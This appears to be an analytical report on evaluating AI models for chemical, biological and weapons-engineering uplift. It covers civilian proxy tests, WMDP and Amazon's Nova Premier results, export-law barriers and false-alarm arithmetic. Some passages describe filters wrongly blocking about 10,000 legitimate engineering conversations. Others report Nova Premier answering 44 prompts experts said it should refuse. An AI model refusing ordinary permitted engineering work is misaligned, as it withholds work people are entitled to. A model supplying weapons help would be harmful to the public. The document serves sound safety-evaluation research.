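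But a model does not need to put a skill into words if it can try something, see the result and adjust. OpenAI worked with a biosecurity start-up to have GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. Adapting instructions to local conditions is largely this kind of trial and correction, so the tacit-knowledge argument looks weaker here than it did for written protocols. Each round still takes as long as the experiment itself, and a person or machine has to carry it out.

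Her third point has barely been tested. Project Fetch offers slight evidence for it. The team without Claude asked one another 44% more questions, and members of both teams guessed that this team would do better in a quiz on the software. If each person works mainly with an assistant, a group may finish sooner but learn less. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) provides similar evidence about individuals. AI help raised people's scores in a game, but once they lost that help, they did not reliably beat people who had never had it. When the benefit lasts only as long as the access, a developer can remove most of it by cutting off the user.

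Machines that do the work themselves challenge the argument more directly, because they make some manual skill unnecessary. Nobody on either Project Fetch team had to know how a four-legged robot keeps its balance, since the manufacturer had already solved that. Kathleen Vogel reports similar worries about automated "cloud" laboratories, which customers can use remotely. In these cases the skill is built into a product or service, and anyone who cannot get that product or service still needs the skill. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls already slow covert programmes by forcing them to combine incompatible equipment from different sources. If AI makes capable machines easier to use, controls on who can obtain them will matter more.

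## The case for and against testing on adjacent civilian problems

Trials with real equipment are slow and expensive, and in engineering there are very few of them. One way around this would be to measure how much a model helps people with adjacent civilian problems, meaning legitimate engineering tasks that draw on some of the same science as a controlled field. The argument for such tests runs as follows:

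1. Some of the skills a model brings to civilian engineering also help with work in controlled fields.
2. Tests confined to weapons questions miss some of those skills.
3. Tests on civilian problems can detect them.
4. The result would change what a developer or a government does.
5. So evaluators should include civilian problems in their tests.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, a test could measure an important skill well and still be a waste of money if nobody would act on the score.

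### Shared skills and missing facts

The filtering experiments count against the first premise. Models trained without medical data did badly on medicine even though they had learned biology. Similarly, a model could be very good at civilian engineering but lack the specialised facts that a controlled field requires.

A defender of civilian tests can reply that the model need not know those facts. Fault-finding and planning are useful in almost any workshop, and a user who already has the specialised knowledge may want only ordinary help. This argument works for a trained team in a state programme, but much less well for a beginner, who would also need the missing facts. Developers' thresholds for known weapons mostly concern beginners, so a developer that adopted civilian tests for this reason would also need a threshold for trained users.

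### What direct tests miss

The best-known direct test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), developed by a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. WMDP is also a proxy, because the consortium removed sensitive information before publishing the questions, leaving only those about knowledge close to the most dangerous material.

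In 2025, Amazon used WMDP and two tests of ordinary laboratory work to assess its model Nova Premier for CBRN risks. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each about a published procedure to which the test's makers added an error, and the model must choose the right correction. In BioLP-Bench, models must also find mistakes, in 11 procedures, but they write out their answers, which another language model grades. Amazon compared the results with those of an older model, Nova Pro.

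| Test | What it covers | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Hazardous knowledge | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | Ordinary laboratory work | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | Ordinary laboratory work | 10% | 23% |

An evaluator with only the WMDP scores would have seen almost no difference between the two models, but the ordinary tests showed a large one. This is good evidence for the second premise, with some reservations. Nova Pro's biology score was already high, so it had less room to rise. ProtocolQA is also short, so the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain is wide, from about 1 to 27 points if we treat the two models' results as independent samples. Finally, a model that finds more mistakes in written procedures might not help people more.

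Amazon used the ordinary tests to guide a closer evaluation, not as the final judgment. In that evaluation, Nemesys Insights put 120 biological prompts to Nova Premier and had three experts score each reply. The model's direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing Amazon's threshold, and Amazon judged the model safe to release.

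A critic could use this same example to argue that assessments already capture general skills, since evaluators use ordinary laboratory tests. The Frontier Model Forum also lists broad knowledge exams alongside WMDP, because the broad exams can reveal jumps in performance that specialised tests might miss. In a full simulation, evaluators don't have to name the missing skill in advance, because any useful help from the model will improve the participants' results.

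That objection is strong for biology but weaker for engineering, where Anthropic and OpenAI have published no comparable set of tests and a realistic simulation would need a workshop and skilled staff. The second premise is therefore most plausible in engineering, the field with the least evidence about the other three premises.

### Export law and foreign testers

Direct tests may also miss things because the best testers cannot take part. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that many of the world's leading biosecurity experts are not American. A tester's prompt, the model's answer and the tester's report may all contain controlled technology, so showing them to a British colleague in the same office may be a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within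 weeks. A company can delay its product, leave foreign experts out or risk breaking the law.

The difficulty is worse under the ITAR than under the EAR. The EAR let companies share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but they do not cover information about biological agents. Both agencies can issue multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to named people, so a company that plans ahead could avoid much of the delay.

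Another American rule forbids US citizens anywhere in the world from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. A researcher who gets a model to describe such work, to test whether it can, might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as a violation, and they want the Bureau of Industry and Security to say so explicitly. They also propose exceptions for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for officials to inspect. These would cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests as well as biological ones.

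Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a company that cancelled or cut short an evaluation because of export law. But OpenAI has complained about the rules, and its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the White House for general authorisations covering CBRN safety work with vetted staff, or for confirmation that companies don't need them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but it is also one of the few organisations that would know how much the rules hinder such work.

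Events in 2026 did not obviously help. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June shut out Anthropic's foreign employees and the UK's AI Security Institute. In July, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argued that American laboratories could protect national security and still recruit abroad if they vetted staff according to risk. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restricted chips and remote access to computing power, but its summary does not mention safety testing. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry, which makes informal reassurance harder to get.

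Civilian problems would avoid much of this trouble, because engineers of any nationality can usually discuss civilian engineering freely. This practical advantage doesn't affect whether the tests measure the right thing. If the law is the obstacle, authorising vetted testers would remove it without changing the tests. A written explanation of why a civilian problem resembles a controlled one might also contain controlled technology, and the company would then need a licence to show it to foreign staff.

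### What makes a proxy task valid

The third premise, that civilian tests can detect the relevant skills, depends on what evaluators want to predict. Suppose a town chooses lifeguards for a surf beach by timing them in a swimming pool. This may work fairly well, since strong swimmers tend to do well in both places. If a coach then teaches every candidate to turn faster at the wall, their pool times will improve, but faster turns won't help them in the sea. The town can reasonably use pool times to judge the candidates' ability, but not to judge how much the coaching helped them in the surf.

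Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from a model's help. A civilian task is a valid proxy for uplift on a controlled task if the models that help people most with the first also help them most with the second. Showing that good engineers do well at both tasks is not enough to establish this.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check this:

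1. Experts rate every task on a common set of features, such as its complexity, the knowledge and resources it requires, and the risk it poses. The example in the paper has 18 features.
2. A formula turns the ratings of any two tasks into a similarity score.
3. Researchers measure uplift on both tasks in many pairs and find out how well one result predicts the other.
4. From those results they estimate how similar two tasks must be before one can stand in for the other.

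Nobody has yet tested the scheme, and Vaccaro and colleagues present its numbers as illustrations. Even the standard for a valid proxy is unsettled. The main text gives an R² above 0.25 as an example, meaning that the proxy predicts more than a quarter of the variation in results. The appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which is much less demanding, because

0.25² = 0.0625,

or about 6% of the variation. A proxy that only just passed would leave 94% unexplained. To explain a quarter, it would need a correlation of 0.5.

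The similarity formula also has a flaw as printed, because it can give a high score to two tasks that are not alike. If two features each have a weight of one half, a task rated 0.5 on both gets a similarity of 1 with itself, but also with a quite different task rated 1 on one feature and 0 on the other.

A larger difficulty is that the third step requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which is what they were trying to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers first show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, and only then extend the findings to less similar ones. Researchers could do the first part entirely with harmless tasks, but the last and most important step, from harmless tasks to a weapons task, would still be an extrapolation.

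Vaccaro and colleagues warn that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones. A malicious user has to hide the work and may exploit weaknesses in a system, while an ordinary user works within its rules. Evaluators also care about the most that a determined person could achieve, whereas most studies of AI assistance report an average. Metal and electricity behave the same way whatever the engineer intends, which supports using civilian tests for the technical part of a job. Those tests don't cover the difficulty of buying parts or asking colleagues for advice while keeping the purpose secret.

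Proxies can also fail within a single field. In a study described in the CSIS article, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift when novices worked in a real laboratory. The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator who relied on written plans would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. An evaluator using a written test of civilian engineering would have to infer practical performance from written answers, and also performance on controlled work from performance on civilian work.

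The choice of measure also affects how tasks compare. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to express uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. If half of participants can already do a civilian task, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone succeeds with the model. On a hard task, a rise from 2% to 10% gives a ratio of 5. A developer comparing the two ratios might conclude that the model helped far more with the hard task, even though it enabled many more people to succeed at the easy one.

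This has already caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that Anthropic once described a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk. If scores stop at 100%, no model could ever reach

5 × 25% = 125%.

### What a high score reveals

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Epoch AI examined the biological tests that eight AI companies use on their models. Its main criticism is that high scores are hard to interpret. A model that does well might be dangerous or might just be good at exams, because the tests leave out so much of the difficulty of real work. Low scores are more informative, since a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk.

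Epoch AI considers both kinds of test in Amazon's assessment weak evidence of danger. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, models must find artificial errors in published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI prefers a virology troubleshooting test designed to cover practical knowledge that people cannot find online. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities. That test is better mainly because it is closer to the sensitive work, which is a reason against testing on problems further from that work.

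The criticism has become more serious as models have improved. Most of the public biology tests were already close to saturation when Epoch AI wrote, so every leading model got the ambiguous result. The best models still score only about 50% on the hardest civilian engineering tests, so those tests can still distinguish good engineering models from mediocre ones. But a model's engineering skill does not necessarily show whether it is dangerous.

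Low scores might still be useful as evidence that a model lacks a capability of concern. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" such a capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of its examples, a score below that of human novices counts as strong evidence against the capability, while a higher score counts as weak evidence for it and leads to more testing.

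The same reasoning could apply to a civilian test, but only if the test measures a skill that the controlled work requires. A model that lacked the skill then couldn't supply it. The strongest general models seldom score low enough to rule anything out, so this reasoning rarely applies to them.

### False alarms

The fourth premise is that the result would change a decision, and how it would change that decision matters a great deal. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 100 of which are of concern because they would give people substantial help in a controlled field. A broad engineering test flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 270 of the other 900, because many harmless models are good at engineering too.

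| | Of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 630 | 640 |

The share of flags that are right is

90 ÷ 360 = 25%.

The test flags nine in ten of the models of concern, but three in four of the models it flags are harmless, because harmless models outnumbered models of concern nine to one.

The test would be quite useful as a first screen. Only 10 of the 640 models it clears are of concern, about 1.6%, compared with 10% of all 1,000 models. Evaluators could then run a more thorough test on the remaining 360 models instead of all 1,000. If that test flagged 90% of the models of concern that reached it and 10% of the others, it would flag 81 + 27 = 108 models, and 75% of those flags would be right. Together, the two tests would miss 19 of the original 100 models of concern. These figures assume that the two tests err independently.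 If general competence also raises scores on the thorough test, that test will flag many of the same harmless models.

Restricting every flagged model is harder to justify. Say that each restriction costs C in lost legitimate use, and that restricting a model of concern prevents harm worth H. Restrictions are worthwhile only if

90 × H > 360 × C, or H > 4 × C.

That condition is easy to meet if the harm is catastrophic and the restriction prevents it. It is much harder to meet if a determined user can switch to an equally good model, because H then falls towards zero while C does not.

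The figures also depend on which models are tested. If only 10 of the 1,000 were of concern and the test was just as accurate, it would flag 9 of them and 297 others, so about 3% of its flags would be right. If 500 were of concern, 75% of its flags would be right. A broad test's flags are therefore most reliable among frontier models, where the share of concern is probably highest. But developers already examine those models closely, so a flag there is least likely to change what they do.

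A defender could reply that civilian tests can inform the decision to test further, rather than the decision to release the model. A sudden gain in civilian engineering could lead a developer to examine a controlled field that it does not currently test at all. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers set in advance an increase in performance that triggers a fuller assessment, so the mechanism exists. This is the best case for the fourth premise, because the civilian test only has to show that something has changed.

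### The cost to legitimate engineers

Mistakes do more harm when a developer responds to a flag by blocking users' questions, because a filter classifies conversations, and malicious users are far rarer than models of concern. If ten of a million engineering conversations are malicious, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 legitimate conversations. Roughly one block in 1,100 will be correct. The engineers most affected will be those whose ordinary work is closest to a controlled field.

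A Just Security article makes a similar argument about blocking everything that export law might control, and adds that American companies would lose ground to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The article doesn't measure any of these losses, and there are few published figures on wrongly refused engineering questions, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

Filters can also miss requests they should block. In Amazon's assessment, Nova Premier directly answered 44 prompts that experts had said it should definitely refuse, which Krishna and colleagues report as a 61% false-negative rate. A tighter filter could still block the wrong people, because civilian and weapons engineers may ask the same question in the same words.

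### When a match becomes a guide

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to publish their task descriptions with the similarity scores, so that others can place new proxies on the same scale. This would be good practice in most fields, but here readers could use the scores to find the harmless tasks that most resemble dangerous ones. Someone could then use those tasks to train staff for a weapons programme without attracting attention. Better validation would make the scores more useful for this purpose as well as for evaluation.

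Public control lists already show which equipment worries officials, but they do not show how to acquire a skill. A validated match between a civilian problem and a weapons problem would, because people could practice safely and legally on the civilian one. The Law Reform Institute kept its test categories secret for a comparable reason.

The civilian test itself is usually harmless, so evaluators could publish it and keep confidential which weapons technology it matches. Outsiders would then see the scores but couldn't judge what they meant. McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution to this kind of problem, which is to let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement.

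The value of such a statement depends on the body's expertise and on what it agrees to vouch for. McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers only the quality of reporting, and they say that a report can meet it even if the underlying test is badly flawed. For a secret match, the independent body would have to check the validation as well as the reporting.

### Screening, closed tests and marginal risk

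Evaluators have alternatives to matching civilian tasks with controlled ones. The one that takes the fewest resources is to screen models with general tests and examine the strong ones more closely. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can start during training by measuring how well a model predicts scientific and technical text. The Forum also wants experts to assess qualitatively new abilities separately, since a model could become more useful in a laboratory without improving on the usual tests.

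Screening models by general ability is an alternative to testing them on civilian engineering problems. Engineering scores roughly follow general ability, so a separate civilian test is worth running only if it predicts uplift in a controlled field better than a general score does. Nobody has published evidence that it does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks, but there is little data to base a forecast on. Their survey of public studies contains only nine uplift ratios, from five evaluations with different tasks.

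Closed government testing would let evaluators use problems much closer to actual weapons work. Officials can use classified information, which OpenAI says a full study of nuclear risks requires, and they do not have to publish the questions. Lehane wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have more staff and to serve as the government's "front door" for AI companies. Under his proposal, sensitive data that companies share would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. He also asks Congress to protect participating companies from state laws on frontier AI safety. That would encourage companies to take part, but the public would depend more on tests it cannot see.

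Secrecy also has scientific drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never read, and security clearances can exclude foreign experts as effectively as export law does. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes review study plans before data collection and keep secure records of the results, which would at least let approved reviewers check the work. For the most sensitive fields, closed testing with this kind of review seems better than a public civilian proxy, because it measures weapons-related ability directly and discloses less.

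In the CSIS article, Carter Musheno recommends marginal-risk analysis, which means assessing what a model adds to an actor's existing resources. He compares those resources to a ladder, and the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate. A model may add rungs, but a state with trained staff and factories starts much higher than a novice. The same engineering skill in a model might therefore make the outcome feasible for the state and leave the novice far short of it.

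The picture is helpful, but it can mislead when every stage of a project is essential. A person with nine of ten required things may be no closer to success than a person with five if nobody can supply the tenth. Musheno partly allows for this by asking evaluators to name the obstacle a model weakens and the physical constraints that remain. He also asks whether the same skill would help defenders, which evaluators can't tell from a benchmark score or an uplift ratio.

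This kind of analysis addresses the fourth premise best because it connects a test result to an outcome that someone might want to prevent, but it still needs measurements. Musheno recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other departments and the national laboratories to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Trials on civilian problems could provide some of the data on experts, since trained engineers can legally take part, but only after someone had shown that the tasks were valid proxies. Evaluators cannot run such trials on foreign weapons programmes, so estimates for states will depend heavily on expert judgement whichever tests they choose.
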